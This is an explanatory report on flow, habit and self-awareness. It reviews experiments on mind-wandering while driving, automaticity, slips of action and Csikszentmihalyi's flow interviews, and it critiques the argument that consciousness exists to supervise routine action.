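# Flow, habit and self-awareness, and the theory that consciousness supervises routine action

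## The question and the terms it needs

Flow is full absorption in a demanding task that a person has the skill to meet. It feels effortless, and people usually enjoy it. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers because the person has repeated it there many times, with little regard to whether they currently want its result. People describe both in much the same way, saying that they acted competently while hardly aware of themselves. Some theorists take such reports as a clue to what consciousness is for. They hold that people do most everyday things by practised routine, without consciousness, and need it as a supervisor only when a routine cannot handle the situation.

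Two cases show what the theory has to explain. A man drives home along the road he takes every day and remembers nothing of the journey when he arrives. He must have stopped at the red lights and kept to his lane, because he got home with the car undamaged. The philosopher David Armstrong made a driver of this sort famous. A woman climbs a rock face close to the limit of her ability and for an hour never thinks of herself. *Forgetting ourselves in flow* (Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues, 2024) quotes an expert climber on this state: "you aren't thinking of yourself as separate from the immediate activity". Another climber compared it to things becoming automatic, but added, "and yet you are more concentrated", which people don't usually say about a routine drive home.

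Waterman (2022), in *Zoned-In and Zoned-Out*, draws the contrast using a baseball outfielder instead of a climber. The outfielder dives for a sinking ball with no time to calculate its speed or angle, so he relies on practised skill, as the commuter does when steering. But before the pitch he chose where to stand based on what he knew of the batter, and he concentrated harder as the pitcher got ready to throw. The commuter's conscious attention is on a passenger's story or on dinner, or it drifts. Waterman concludes that these are different kinds of experience and rejects the continuum between them proposed by Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, the psychologist who introduced the concept of flow in 1975. Driving takes so little of the commuter's attention that he can think about other things, whereas the climb takes all of the climber's attention.

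In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* (2017), Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues had nine people drive the same 20-minute stretch of simulated highway, out and back, on five days. When a tone sounded at intervals, the drivers reported whether they had just been thinking about the driving. At 70 per cent of the tones they had been thinking about something else, which means they were still conscious while their minds were off the driving. The researchers had made the drive monotonous to encourage mind wandering, with a nearly straight road and no traffic, so the figure probably wouldn't hold on a city street.

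The climber and the driver have lost nearly opposite things. The climber is fully aware of the rock and has no thoughts about herself, while the driver has lost track of the road and may be thinking only about himself, going over the quarrel at work, what he should have answered, and how he will look tomorrow.

### Kinds of self-awareness

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from using "self-awareness" for several capacities that can vary independently. They are easiest to distinguish by adding them one at a time to the example of the rock climber.

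A climber who sees the next hold and feels the grit under her fingers is conscious of the task, even if she has no thoughts about herself.

If she wonders whether she is getting too old for such routes, she has reflective self-awareness, meaning that she has made herself the object of her own thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* gives the example of a person who is asked to describe a pain in the foot and must step back from the pain to examine it. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues distinguish two varieties of reflective self-awareness. In one, people picture themselves at another time, such as on the beach next summer. In the other, they think of themselves in general terms, as a certain kind of being with a certain history.

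Now her friends arrive below, and she starts to worry that she looks clumsy. This is social self-consciousness, awareness of oneself through the eyes of others. It often takes the form of reflection, but the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre argued that another person's gaze can make someone feel like an object before they have had any thought about it.

Pre-reflective self-awareness is the hardest of these terms to define. It is the supposed sense that an experience or action is one's own, present without any thinking about oneself. Sartre's example is a man counting the cigarettes in a case. He is attending to the cigarettes, not thinking of himself as counting, yet if somebody asks what he is doing, he replies at once, "I am counting." Sartre inferred that the man had been aware of his counting all along, though not as an object of attention. Similarly, someone pushed from behind while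 walking feels at once that the movement is not their own, which suggests that they had a background sense of control over their steps before the push. Critics doubt that any such sense exists before people reflect.

Self-monitoring is the checking of one's own actions or mental processes for errors, and it need not involve awareness. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered what skilled typists saw on the screen, correcting some of their mistakes and inserting others. The typists slowed down after their real mistakes, including those corrected on the screen, but not after the inserted ones. When asked, though, many went by the screen, taking the blame for the inserted errors and not knowing about the corrected ones.

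Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, found that people can correct a mistake without noticing that they have done so. People typed dictated words against a deadline and reported after each word whether they had made an error. In the stricter of two studies, typists denied making any error in about 10 per cent of the mistyped words in which they had pressed backspace. When then asked directly whether they had tried to correct something, they still said no in 61 per cent of these cases. Forgetting may explain some of these denials, but they did not cluster in the middle of words, where memory for a sequence is usually worst.

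Brain recordings give less settled evidence on the same point. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* challenges the common belief that the brain registers errors that people never notice. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, report the reverse case, in which people know they have made a mistake without showing the early electrical signal that normally follows one.

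Metacognition means representing and regulating one's own mental processes. The climber uses it when she judges how sure she is that she remembers the route. In Frith's example, a person with a word on the tip of their tongue feels that they know it (monitoring) and goes through the alphabet to find it (control). Researchers measure metacognition explicitly, by asking people how confident they are, or implicitly, by watching how they bet on their own answers. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* treats explicit metacognition as serving communication between people and implicit metacognition as serving each person's control of their own behaviour. Frith leaves open whether the typists' automatic checking counts as metacognition, but this report classes it as self-monitoring.

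Meta-awareness is noticing what is currently in one's mind. The commuter has it when he catches himself planning dinner. It comes and goes, and it can be partial. *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* describes a driver who knows that he has been thinking about his partner but has not noticed that the thoughts are sad. Baldwin and colleagues measured meta-awareness by asking drivers who reported wandering thoughts whether they had known about the wandering before the tone sounded. They had in 65 per cent of cases. A person can therefore know that he is thinking about something other than the road, so "he was driving unconsciously" poorly describes most of what happened in that simulator.

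### Attention, brain networks and prediction

Attention is the selection of some information for fuller processing at the expense of the rest. It can turn outward, to the road, or inward, to memories and plans. In *Walking Without Awareness*, about half of the walkers were thinking of something other than their journey. Those who were attending to the walk and its surroundings were the most likely to report a signboard on the route, although the effect was small.

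Two sets of connected brain regions come up often in research on flow and mind-wandering. The default mode network includes the medial prefrontal cortex, at the midline behind the forehead, and the posterior cingulate cortex, further back. It is often active when people rest, let their minds wander or think about themselves, according to reviews such as *The Journey of the Default Mode Network*. The executive control network, often called the frontoparietal network, consists of regions on the outer sides of the frontal and parietal lobes and is active when people hold their attention on a demanding goal.

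When a task in the outside world becomes demanding, activity typically rises in the executive control network and falls in the default mode network, according to *Understanding cognitive control in aging*. But *Prefrontal contributions to the stability and variability of thought and conscious experience* describes control regions working together with the core of the default mode network when people deliberately steer their own thoughts. Lower default mode network activity in a scan is a reason to suspect that someone is thinking less about themselves, but it is not a measure of self-awareness.

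The remaining terms come from theories on which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver. A prediction error is the difference between what the brain expected and what it received. Precision is the confidence given to a prediction or a signal; technically it is the inverse of the variance, so a signal that scatters widely has low precision. In the simplest case the brain corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error:

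new estimate = prediction + w × (signal − prediction), where w = signal precision ÷ (signal precision + prediction precision)

Suppose the commuter expects the car ahead to be 40 metres away but sees it at 30. In clear air the variance of what he sees might be 1 and that of his expectation 4, which gives precisions of 1 and 0.25. Then w is 0.8, and his estimate moves to 32 metres. In fog the variance of what he sees might be 16, so w is only 0.2 and the same 10-metre error moves his estimate to 38. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues use this kind of weighting to explain flow. They propose that the brain gives high precision to its predictions of how an action will unfold and feel.

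### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the reasoning that leads from flow and habit to a supervisory consciousness looks like this:

1. Self-awareness falls in flow and in routine action.
2. Performance does not suffer.
3. So practised action does not need whatever fell away.
4. What fell away is consciousness, or the important part of it.
5. So the job of consciousness is what these states lack, namely the handling of novelty and uncertainty.

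Dere (2024), in *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing*, proposes that people do not need conscious processing to drive a car, prepare a meal or take a shower, because scripts, habits and motor programs suffice. In Dere's account, conscious processing begins when something unexpected poses a new problem, and it also serves planning and imagining the future. Dere offers this account as a reasonable starting assumption for research. *What is consciousness and what it is for* counts the link between consciousness and complex tasks, especially novel ones, among the most widely accepted hypotheses about its function.

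Each of the five steps can fail while the others stand.

The evidence for the fall in self-awareness (step 1) is largely what people say afterwards, and researchers have not agreed on what people lose. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues collect descriptions from earlier work that include a loss of awareness of oneself, a loss of oneself "as a social actor" and a loss of reflective self-consciousness. A climber who stops worrying about her audience fits the second description even if she keeps assessing her own technique. Jalife, Harteveld and Holmgård (2021), in *From Flow to Fuse*, trace much of the vagueness in the concept of flow to its origins in observation and self-report. For the driver, step 1 may be false. Reflective self-awareness can rise on a dull road, because people whose minds wander often think about their own affairs.

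Whether performance holds up (step 2) depends on what the researchers measure. In the simulator, Baldwin and colleagues found that drivers kept a steadier position in the lane and made fewer steering corrections while their minds wandered. This is weak evidence that performance holds up, because the road was empty and nothing on it called for a quick reaction. The drivers' brains also responded less strongly to the tone when their minds had been wandering, a sign that they were paying less attention to outside events. *Failure to see money on a tree* summarises experiments in which people reacted more slowly to braking events during mind-wandering, and *The distracted mind on the wheel* links a general tendency to mind-wandering with responsibility for road crashes. People whose thoughts wander a lot may also differ from other drivers in other ways, so the crash data alone cannot settle whether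 mind-wandering makes driving worse. Together with the slower reactions to braking, though, the crash data make it hard to say that distracted drivers drive as well as attentive ones.

Even if performance holds up, this would not show that practised action can do without what fell away (step 3), because the need may have come earlier. The outfielder's catch depended on his decision about where to stand, but a test made only while he was in the air would make that decision seem irrelevant. The loss may also be partial, leaving enough of the capacity to support the action.

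The climber causes the most trouble at step 4, which equates what fell away with consciousness. She stops thinking about herself but is vividly conscious of the rock. Only someone who already believes that consciousness consists in the mind's representing its own states has a reason to treat her loss of reflection as a loss of consciousness, and even then she might still be representing her states in a way she could not report. The driver is a better case for this step, since he seems to lack awareness of the road itself. But his evidence is that he remembers nothing, and a person can forget what they were fully conscious of at the time.

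The last step (step 5) infers a function for consciousness. If consciousness were absent whenever action is routine, that would show where people can do without it, but not what it does elsewhere. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* assigns separate jobs to three kinds of consciousness: alarm, learning about the environment and, for self-consciousness, long-term planning. On that division, a climber who loses her reflective self is doing without long-term planning, which she does not need on the wall, and we learn nothing from her case about the other two kinds. Earl (2014), in *The biological function of consciousness*, accepts that consciousness goes with flexible, non-automatic responses but denies that it supervises anything. In Earl's account, conscious experience is the information that a separate, unconscious decision-making mechanism uses.

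"Uncertainty" can also mean two things here. The climber has outcome uncertainty, because she does not know whether she will reach the top, but she has little action uncertainty, because at each moment she knows what to do next. The commuter has little of either. If consciousness exists to deal with uncertain outcomes, then flow should involve a great deal of consciousness, because flow depends on a real challenge.

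## What practice and habit remove from awareness

A learner driver has to think about the clutch, the mirror and the car behind, usually one after another and often too late. Ten years later, the same person drives home while planning dinner. He may have lost awareness of how he drives, awareness that he is driving, or awareness of himself. Step 1 of the argument depends on which of these he has lost, and evidence for one loss is not evidence for the others.

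### How a task becomes automatic

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, followed the effects of practice on a search task that people could learn from scratch. Before each trial, participants memorised a few characters. They then saw twenty displays in quick succession, each with up to four characters, and had to say whether any of the memorised ones had appeared.

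The results depended on whether targets kept their role from trial to trial. Under consistent mapping, a character that served as a target never appeared as a distractor. For example, a participant might always search for digits among consonants. Under varied mapping, a consonant that was a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next. With varied mapping, people did much worse as they had more characters to remember and inspect, as expected if they compared the items one at a time. With consistent mapping, the number of characters made almost no difference, and even the hardest consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one.

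People already know the difference between digits and letters, so Shiffrin and Schneider repeated the training with consonants alone. Four new participants looked for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. At 200 milliseconds per display, they caught little more than half of the targets at first. After 1,500 trials they caught about 90 per cent, and their false alarms had fallen from about 12 per cent to 3. The researchers then cut the time to 120 milliseconds, and after 600 more trials the participants caught about 82 per cent. The researchers estimated that someone searching item by item would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per display to do as well.

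Then they swapped the two sets of letters, so that the old targets became distractors. The participants knew about the swap, but their performance still fell well below their level as beginners. They had first reached 90 per cent after about 900 trials, and getting back there took about 2,100. The old targets apparently kept attracting their attention whether they wanted this or not.

All four participants said they rehearsed the memorised letters for roughly the first 600 trials, and that this took a lot of attention. After that they no longer noticed themselves rehearsing and only glanced at the letters before each trial. The rehearsal came back after the swap and eased off again with another week of practice. The sample is small, but the reports fit the accuracy figures. The participants still had to report every target they found, so they can hardly have lost awareness of the search itself.

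Logan (1988) proposed in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* that effort disappears with practice because practice adds memories. The usual view in the 1980s was that practice gradually withdrew attention from a task, and that whatever ran without attention also ran outside consciousness. In Logan's example, a child learning to add first counts, which is slow but reliable. Each time she meets 3 + 4, she also stores the encounter, including the answer, as a separate memory or "instance". The next time she attends to 3 + 4, she starts counting and retrieving her stored memories at the same time, and whichever process finishes first supplies the answer. Counting is usually faster than retrieving a single memory, but when she has thirty, she is very likely to retrieve one of them quickly. Her performance counts as automatic once she answers from memory.

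The race also accounts for the shape of learning curves. In almost every task that anyone has measured, from rolling cigars to proving theorems in geometry, practice brings large gains early and ever smaller ones later. The usual description is a power law:

RT = a + b·N^(−c)

In the equation RT = a + bN^(−c), RT is the time a person takes on a trial and N is the number of practice trials. The least time that perceiving and responding can take is a, the extra time that practice can remove is b, and the rate of learning is c. Suppose a is 0.4 seconds, b is 1 second and c is 0.5. The first trial then takes 1.4 seconds, the fourth 0.9 and the hundredth 0.5. The next 300 trials save only another 0.05 seconds.

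To see where the curve comes from, let the chance that one memory has still not come back after time t be exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the typical retrieval time and k the shape of the spread around it. If N memories race independently, the chance that none has come back is that quantity multiplied by itself N times:

exp(−N·(t/s)^k) = exp(−(t/(s·N^(−1/k)))^k)

This is the same distribution with every time multiplied by N^(−1/k). With k = 2, which gives the example's c = 0.5, a hundred memories cut the winning retrieval time to a tenth. The spread of times shrinks by the same factor as the average, so Logan could predict that people become steadier at the same rate as they become faster.

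The prediction has not held up in every task. In 1997 the psychologist Timothy Rickard had people practise made-up arithmetic problems. By about the sixtieth exposure to each problem, they had switched completely from calculating to remembering. The power law fitted the calculated trials and the remembered trials separately, but it did not fit all the trials together. Logan had expected some distortion during the switch, but had found it small in simulations. Rickard's data are a problem for the race model, but they support the shift from calculating to remembering. Researchers have since applied Logan's idea to reading and typing, and *Motor control for instance* describes an extension to hand movements and foot placement.

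On Logan's account, a practised adult who sees 3 + 4 attends to the problem and is aware of the 7, but no longer counts, even unconsciously. Attention still matters in this theory, because attending to something stores it in memory and retrieves old memories.

### Automaticity is several things

In 1994, the social psychologist John Bargh separated four things people mean when they call a process automatic: the person is not aware of it, did not intend it, needs little attention for it (it is "efficient"), and cannot stop it once it has begun. The commuter's driving fits this description only in part. It takes little attention and he is hazy about the details, but he meant to go home and could pull over if he chose.

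Ten years after analysing the features of automaticity with Jan De Houwer, Moors reviewed the evidence in *Automaticity* (2016) and found that these features don't always occur together, although many theorists used to assume that they did. Stop signals that people did not consciously see have made them withhold or delay a response, so some control is possible without awareness of what prompted it. Erotic pictures that people did not consciously see have drawn their attention, so attention doesn't guarantee awareness. Moors recommends that anyone who calls a process automatic should say which feature they mean.

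Moors defines being conscious of a process as being conscious of its input, its output and how the one becomes the other. If any of these is missing, the process counts as unconscious. This condition is easy to meet. Shiffrin and Schneider's trained participants met it because they knew the letters and their own answers but not how they got from one to the other. Almost everyone who recognises a face meets it too. Calling driving "unconscious" in this sense therefore doesn't imply that the driver doesn't see the road.

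Masked priming is the standard laboratory case of a process that begins without awareness or intention. A researcher flashes the word "chair" and immediately covers it with a pattern so that the participant doesn't see it. The participant then recognises "table" faster than an unrelated word. *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing* (Kiefer, Adams and Zovko, 2012) collects evidence that even this effect depends on attention and on what the person is trying to do. In one experiment, a cue told people when to attend. A hidden word shown at that moment changed the brain's electrical response to the next word, but the effect disappeared when the cue came a second too early. Hidden shapes speed up responses to similar shapes while people are judging shapes, but not while they are judging colours.

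Kiefer and colleagues infer that people's current tasks prepare them to react to some unseen things and not to others. In their model, people can adjust a response afterwards only if they consciously saw the thing they were responding to. If the same holds for driving, the commuter's intention to get home already shapes how he reacts to what he barely notices. His inattentive driving would then still depend on his goal, so it would be a poor example of fully automatic action.

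### Habit and skill

Practice produces both habits and skills, and people easily confuse them because both feel effortless. Unlike a skill, a habit continues after the person stops wanting its result. Researchers on animal learning test for this by devaluing a reward. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make it dislike that food, for instance by making it ill after eating it. They then return the rat to the lever with no food available, so that it cannot learn anything new from the result. If the rat no longer presses the lever, it had been pressing to get the food, but if it keeps pressing, it has a habit.

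The same test can be applied to the commuter as a thought experiment. Suppose his firm moves across town, and on the first Monday he takes the old exit. The turn was a habit, because he made it even though it no longer got him anything he wanted. His steering is a skill. If a passenger feels sick, he takes the bends more gently without having to relearn anything, just as a good pianist can play a familiar piece more softly on request. A skill can be as quick and effortless as a habit and still adjust to what the person wants. One drive includes both, so "routine action", in the argument that consciousness supervises it, covers both behaviour that ignores current goals and behaviour that serves them very well.

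Most research on everyday human habits uses a looser test than devaluation. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, counted a behaviour as a habit if people did it just about every day and usually in the same place. By that measure, 35 per cent of the behaviour students reported in one diary study was habit, and 43 per cent in another. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A New Look at Habits and the Interface Between Habits and Goals*, put the share of repeated behaviour in such diaries at about 45 per cent, for both students and people in the wider community. But a student who showers every morning might skip the shower when the hot water fails, and a rat that adjusted in this way would be classed as goal-directed. The percentages show how repetitive life is, and probably overstate how much of it people do regardless of the result.

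Wood and colleagues cite studies in which people's stated intentions predicted their behaviour when it was new or the setting kept changing. When people had often done the same thing in the same setting, their past behaviour was a better predictor. The psychologist Icek Ajzen objected that past behaviour appears to have a strong influence only when researchers have measured vague or unrealistic intentions. Wood and colleagues reply that this would not explain why the influence of past behaviour depends on how stable the setting is.

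People can also become aware of a habit again when they want to break it. In *Can't Control Yourself*, Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues (2010) asked people to record in diaries how they resisted doing things they did not want to do, and followed up with a laboratory experiment. Watching closely for the unwanted response, so as to catch it in time, helped people resist habits. Someone who has just given up smoking, for example, may be unusually aware for some weeks of reaching for a cigarette.

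### What fills the mind during routine

Wood and colleagues ran their diary studies mainly to find out what people think about while acting from habit. Students wore a watch that chimed every hour, and at each chime they wrote down what they were doing and thinking. Seventy students did this for one day in the first study, and 209 others did it for two days in the second. During habitual behaviour, their thoughts were on something else 60 per cent of the time in the first study and 51 per cent in the second, compared with 29 and 36 per cent during other behaviour. The researchers tended to count loosely related thoughts as being about the behaviour, so a student who thought over dinner about needing a healthier diet was counted as thinking about the meal.

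The students were thinking about their habits about 40 per cent of the time, so awareness was far from absent. Wood and colleagues interpret this as sporadic checking.

Diaries cannot show that repetition makes the mind wander, because a familiar task such as brushing one's teeth is also easy, and an easy task might leave the mind free the first time anyone does it. In *Wandering Minds* (2007), Mason, Norton and colleagues kept the tasks the same and varied only the practice. They trained people for four days on particular sequences in memory tasks, then asked them at intervals what they were thinking as they performed practised and new sequences. Thoughts unconnected with anything in front of them made up 32 per cent of the samples during practised sequences, 22 per cent during new ones, and 93 per cent when people merely looked at a mark on the screen. Practice did increase mind-wandering,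 but the ten-point difference only just reached statistical significance, and people seem to have kept to the task most of the time even during practised sequences.

The mind can also wander when a task is demanding. The review *Goal Commitments and the content of thoughts and dreams* cites an experiment in which readers' minds wandered more from difficult texts than from easy ones, and the readers understood less. Zedelius and co-authors ask whether mind-wandering might be a habit, given that it takes up about half of waking life. They point out that frequency alone wouldn't make it one, because a situation also has to trigger it. The ring road might trigger the commuter's thoughts about a quarrel at work.

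On the fifth day Mason and colleagues scanned the participants' brains. The default mode network was more active during practised sequences than during new ones, and the increase was larger in people who described themselves as frequent daydreamers. This looks like a sign of mind-wandering. Gilbert, Dumontheil and colleagues (2007), in *Comment on "Wandering minds"*, objected that people doing a familiar task may also become more watchful of their surroundings, and that researchers cannot tell this apart from daydreaming using the scans. Mason (2007), in *Response to comment on "Wandering Minds"*, accepted that familiar tasks probably bring both, but reported data suggesting that people mainly daydream when they have nothing particular to do.

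Mason and colleagues had sampled people's thoughts on one day and scanned their brains on another. In *Neural Correlates of Ongoing Conscious Experience*, Stawarczyk, Majerus and colleagues (2011) instead interrupted people during the scanned task to ask what was on their minds. Default mode activity rose when thoughts were unrelated to the task, and also when they were unrelated to what people could see or hear.

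That supports the daydreaming reading, but the same network can also be active when people perform a routine correctly. In *Default Mode Contributions to Automated Information Processing*, Vatansever, Menon and Stamatakis (2017) scanned 28 people while they sorted cards by colour, shape or number. The rule changed every ten trials. Participants knew when it had changed but had to find the new one by trial and error, so they spent the first five trials of each block mostly learning the rule and the last five applying it. In the later trials they were faster (about 1.12 seconds against 1.25) and more accurate (99 per cent against 92), and their default mode network was more active. Participants whose default mode network was more strongly coupled with memory regions, such as the hippocampus, also gave their correct answers faster. Distraction would not obviously produce these results. Vatansever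 and colleagues call this an "autopilot" role, which is a strong term for an effect that appears after five cards.

Memory may be the common factor. Konishi, McLaren and colleagues (2015), in *Shaped by the Past*, found that core regions of the default mode network were more active when people judged where a shape had been on the previous trial than when they judged one still on the screen. This is consistent with Logan's theory that a practised person acts by remembering. Kucyi and colleagues (2016) found that default mode activity also increased when people's behaviour was stable, independently of its increase with mind-wandering. High default mode activity in a scan of the commuter would therefore not show whether he was brooding or just driving steadily along a road he knows.

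For step 1, the reports of what people were thinking are better evidence than the scans. They show that routine reduces awareness of the action only partly and only some of the time. They are weaker evidence about awareness of oneself, because Wood and colleagues and Mason and colleagues counted thoughts unrelated to the task, not thoughts about oneself. According to *Mind wandering in reading*, such thoughts often concern pressing worries, past events or plans. It is hard to worry about tomorrow's meeting without picturing oneself in it, though deciding between pasta and soup involves the self much less. Reflective self-awareness therefore seems to rise often when a task becomes routine, and step 1, as a general claim about self-awareness, seems wrong for the commuter. These figures do not show how often it rises.

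### Slips of action

People who are thinking about other things during a routine sometimes carry out the wrong action. Logan mentions a host so deep in conversation with a visiting scholar that he drives them both to the office instead of the restaurant. People also flick the switch for a bulb they know has blown. Psychologists call these errors slips of action, in which a familiar cue triggers something other than what the person intended. Norman and Shallice, in *Attention to Action*, built such cases into a theory in which routines compete for control of behaviour and a supervisory form of attention intervenes when the wrong routine is winning.

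Datta, Cusack and colleagues (2008), in *The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity*, showed 25 volunteers single digits at a steady pace of nearly one a second and asked them to press a button for every digit except 3. Over ten blocks, each person saw about 2,000 digits that called for a press and 250 threes. They all knew the rule, but they slipped and pressed on 41 per cent of the threes. They almost never failed to press for the other digits.

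To study the moment before a slip, the researchers recorded the volunteers' brain activity and measured the P300, an electrical wave that peaks about 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus and is usually larger when people attend to it. On the ordinary trial just before a three, the P300 was smaller if the volunteer was about to wrongly press on the three. Relative to an earlier wave that did not vary, it averaged 0.92 before errors and 1.28 before successes. These ordinary trials were otherwise designed to be alike, with the same kind of digit, the same press and the same chance that a three would come next. Volunteers whose P300 was weaker across the whole session also slipped more often, 47 per cent of the time compared with about 33 per cent for those whose P300 was stronger.

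If only the 2,000 ordinary digits had been scored, the volunteers would have seemed to perform almost perfectly while their attention came and went. As with the simulator's empty road, evidence for step 2 that comes from a stable routine can miss a loss that appears when the person suddenly has to do something else. But this result is about attention, and the volunteers may well have been conscious of every digit, including the threes they got wrong.

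### Unaware, or only forgetful?

When drivers arrive with no memory of part of the journey, psychologists call it a time gap. The drivers may have been unaware during that part, or they may have been aware of it and then forgotten, and people can disagree about which happened.

Vision researchers have had the same argument over inattentional blindness, in which people who are busy with one thing fail to report another in plain view. Jeremy Wolfe suggested in 1999 that they might see the object and immediately forget it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied, as Moors recounts, that people in classic experiments on forgetting say they saw something but cannot say what, whereas people in inattentional blindness experiments say they saw nothing. By Prinz's test the commuter looks more like someone who has forgotten, because he says he must have stopped at the lights but cannot recall doing it.

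Logan's theory gives a reason to expect such forgetting. Attending to something is enough to store it in memory, but it is stored less well when it gets less attention, and people who do two things at once remember less. If the commuter saw a light while rehearsing a quarrel, the memory of it would be poor, and it would be one of hundreds of memories of the same light. Logan's example of someone who can't remember whether they have put two or three scoops of coffee in the pot is a small time gap, and few people would say that they had scooped the coffee unconsciously.

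Asking people during the drive avoids relying on a memory half an hour old. Baldwin and colleagues did this in the simulator and recorded weaker brain responses during mind-wandering, which makes it unlikely that time gaps are just forgetting. But the drivers were asked about their thoughts, and a driver who answers "dinner" may still be seeing the lorry in front of him, as a reader whose mind has drifted may go on taking in words without following the story.

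A sharper test would stop the simulator seconds after a red light and ask drivers what colour the light had been. If drivers whose minds had wandered could answer then, but not at the end of the trip, they had seen the light and forgotten it. If they had braked for it but could not answer even then, that would be much better evidence that they had acted without awareness, though Wolfe could reply that a few seconds is long enough to forget.

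## What people report about losing themselves in flow

People coming out of flow can usually describe the experience at length, unlike a commuter, who has almost nothing to say about his drive home. Most of what psychologists believe about losing oneself in flow began as remarks people made in interviews.

### The interviews

In the early 1970s Csikszentmihalyi set out to learn why people enjoy play. Graduate students familiar with each activity interviewed 30 rock climbers, 30 basketball players, 30 modern dancers, 55 chess players and 30 composers. His first book on flow, published in 1975, also covered surgeons, according to the University of Chicago Magazine.

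People describe flow in very similar ways. A dancer said that the mind does not wander when a performance goes well, and that the body feels "awake all over". A chess player said that the roof could fall in without the player noticing. A physics professor who climbed said that on the rock he could remember only the last 30 seconds. Surgeons emphasized how quickly they could tell whether they were doing well. A bloodless incision shows that the last step worked, whereas they thought an internist never quite knows.

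Csikszentmihalyi's *Flow* (1990) draws on reports from several thousand people, including assembly-line workers, Japanese teenagers in motorcycle gangs and elderly Koreans who meditated. These people had little else in common, but they described their most enjoyable moments in much the same terms, which is the best reason to take their reports seriously.

The interviews are weaker evidence of how common any one feature of flow is. In his first account of the interviews, Csikszentmihalyi chose quotations to illustrate the theory he was building and postponed a systematic analysis. He later wrote that people mention at least one component of flow and often all of them, so someone can describe flow without mentioning any loss of self.

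### Nine components

Ashinoff and Abu-Akel (2019), in *Hyperfocus*, reproduce the usual list of nine components of flow, which Csikszentmihalyi drew up with the psychologist Jeanne Nakamura. Three of them are conditions for entering flow. The task has to stretch the person's skills without exceeding them, and the person needs clear goals from moment to moment and immediate feedback on how they are doing. For example, a climber might be on a route close to her limit, know which hold she wants next, and find out immediately whether it will bear her weight.

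The other six components describe the experience itself:

- intense concentration on the present moment
- a merging of action and awareness
- a loss of reflective self-consciousness
- a sense of control
- a distorted sense of time, which usually seems to pass quickly
- a feeling that the activity is worth doing for its own sake

Not all researchers divide the list this way. Šimleša, Guegan and colleagues (2018), in *The Flow Engine Framework*, note that some theorists count control among the conditions. In their own model, attention and motivation are the processes that produce flow, and absorption is a result. This affects the third step of the argument, that practised action does not need whatever is lost in flow. If the climber stops thinking about herself only because she is concentrating, the concentration may explain why she climbs well, and the loss of self may contribute nothing.

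The match between challenge and skill is the best-studied condition. Csikszentmihalyi first expected any match to produce flow. On a climb graded 7, he predicted, someone whose hardest climb was a 4 would worry, someone at 6 would be in flow, and someone at 10 would be bored. Moneta (2019), in *On the conceptualization and measurement of flow*, describes how later models also required challenge and skill to be above the person's own average. To find out whether the match itself matters, Moneta and Csikszentmihalyi fitted equations such as this one to people's ratings of their daily lives:

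experience = β₀ + β₁ × challenge + β₂ × skill + β₃ × |challenge − skill|

If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the first three terms give the same total for a moment rated 6 for both challenge and skill as for one rated 8 for challenge and 4 for skill. The two moments then differ only in the last term, which is zero for the first and 4β₃ for the second. If β₃ is negative, a mismatch makes the experience worse. Mismatch did worsen many measures, such as concentration and enjoyment, but its effect was small compared with the effects of challenge and skill themselves. For some people, a match made no difference or made things worse. On this evidence, a match helps but does not look like a strict requirement.

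### Losing the self and merging with the action

Csikszentmihalyi argues that people think about themselves so much because they often feel threatened. If strangers in the street grin at someone, that person starts to wonder whether their face is dirty or their walk looks funny. On a hard route, only a climber's climbing is in question, so she has no reason to worry about how she looks. His 1975 account is more social. People need a self to negotiate with others over who should do what, but a game with agreed rules leaves nothing to negotiate, so the players don't need one. If somebody cheats, they have to argue about what should happen next, and they become aware of themselves again.

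Csikszentmihalyi says that people in flow stay aware of their bodies and minds. A violinist has to be aware of every movement of her fingers, and climbers told interviewers that they noticed muscular movements they were normally unaware of. The concept of oneself, the information people use to represent to themselves who they are, does disappear. He calls this "only a loss of consciousness of the self", so his account does not support the claim in step 4 of the argument that consciousness disappears.

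The merging of action and awareness is supposed to be a separate component of flow. A tennis player in flow attends wholly to the ball and the opponent. She is very aware of playing but not of her own awareness. Flow breaks when she looks at the game from outside and asks herself "Am I doing well?" or "What am I doing here?", so it usually comes in short stretches. A champion marathon swimmer who had raced for 24 hours said she thought about her stroke and strategy, but now and then would "wake up" and realise she had not been thinking about the race for a while.

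Merging and loss of self-consciousness are hard to distinguish because Csikszentmihalyi describes merging partly in terms of the self. He writes that people in this state "stop being aware of themselves as separate from the actions they are performing". One of his examples of merging, the expert climber's remark about not thinking of yourself as separate from the activity, would illustrate loss of self-consciousness equally well. He also explains both by saying that the task uses up all the person's attention.

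A person can lose social self-consciousness without merging with the activity, as when a climber forgets her audience but keeps assessing her technique. It is harder to imagine her merging with the climb while still self-conscious, because thinking about herself would divide her attention.

One composer's description fits neither component well. "My hand seems devoid of myself," he said, and he sat watching the music flow out "in a state of awe and wonderment". Csikszentmihalyi treats this as a loss of ego. But the composer has not merged with what his hand is doing, because he is watching it with wonder. He still observes the writing but no longer feels that it is his, which is almost the opposite of the tennis player's state.

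### What the questionnaires ask

For the Flow Questionnaire, researchers showed people some of the quotations from the interviews and asked whether they had ever felt anything similar. One quotation includes the words "I am less aware of myself and my problems", so the description people agree to already includes the loss of self. The questionnaire can be used to estimate how many people recognise the whole description, but it cannot show that losing oneself goes along with the rest of flow.

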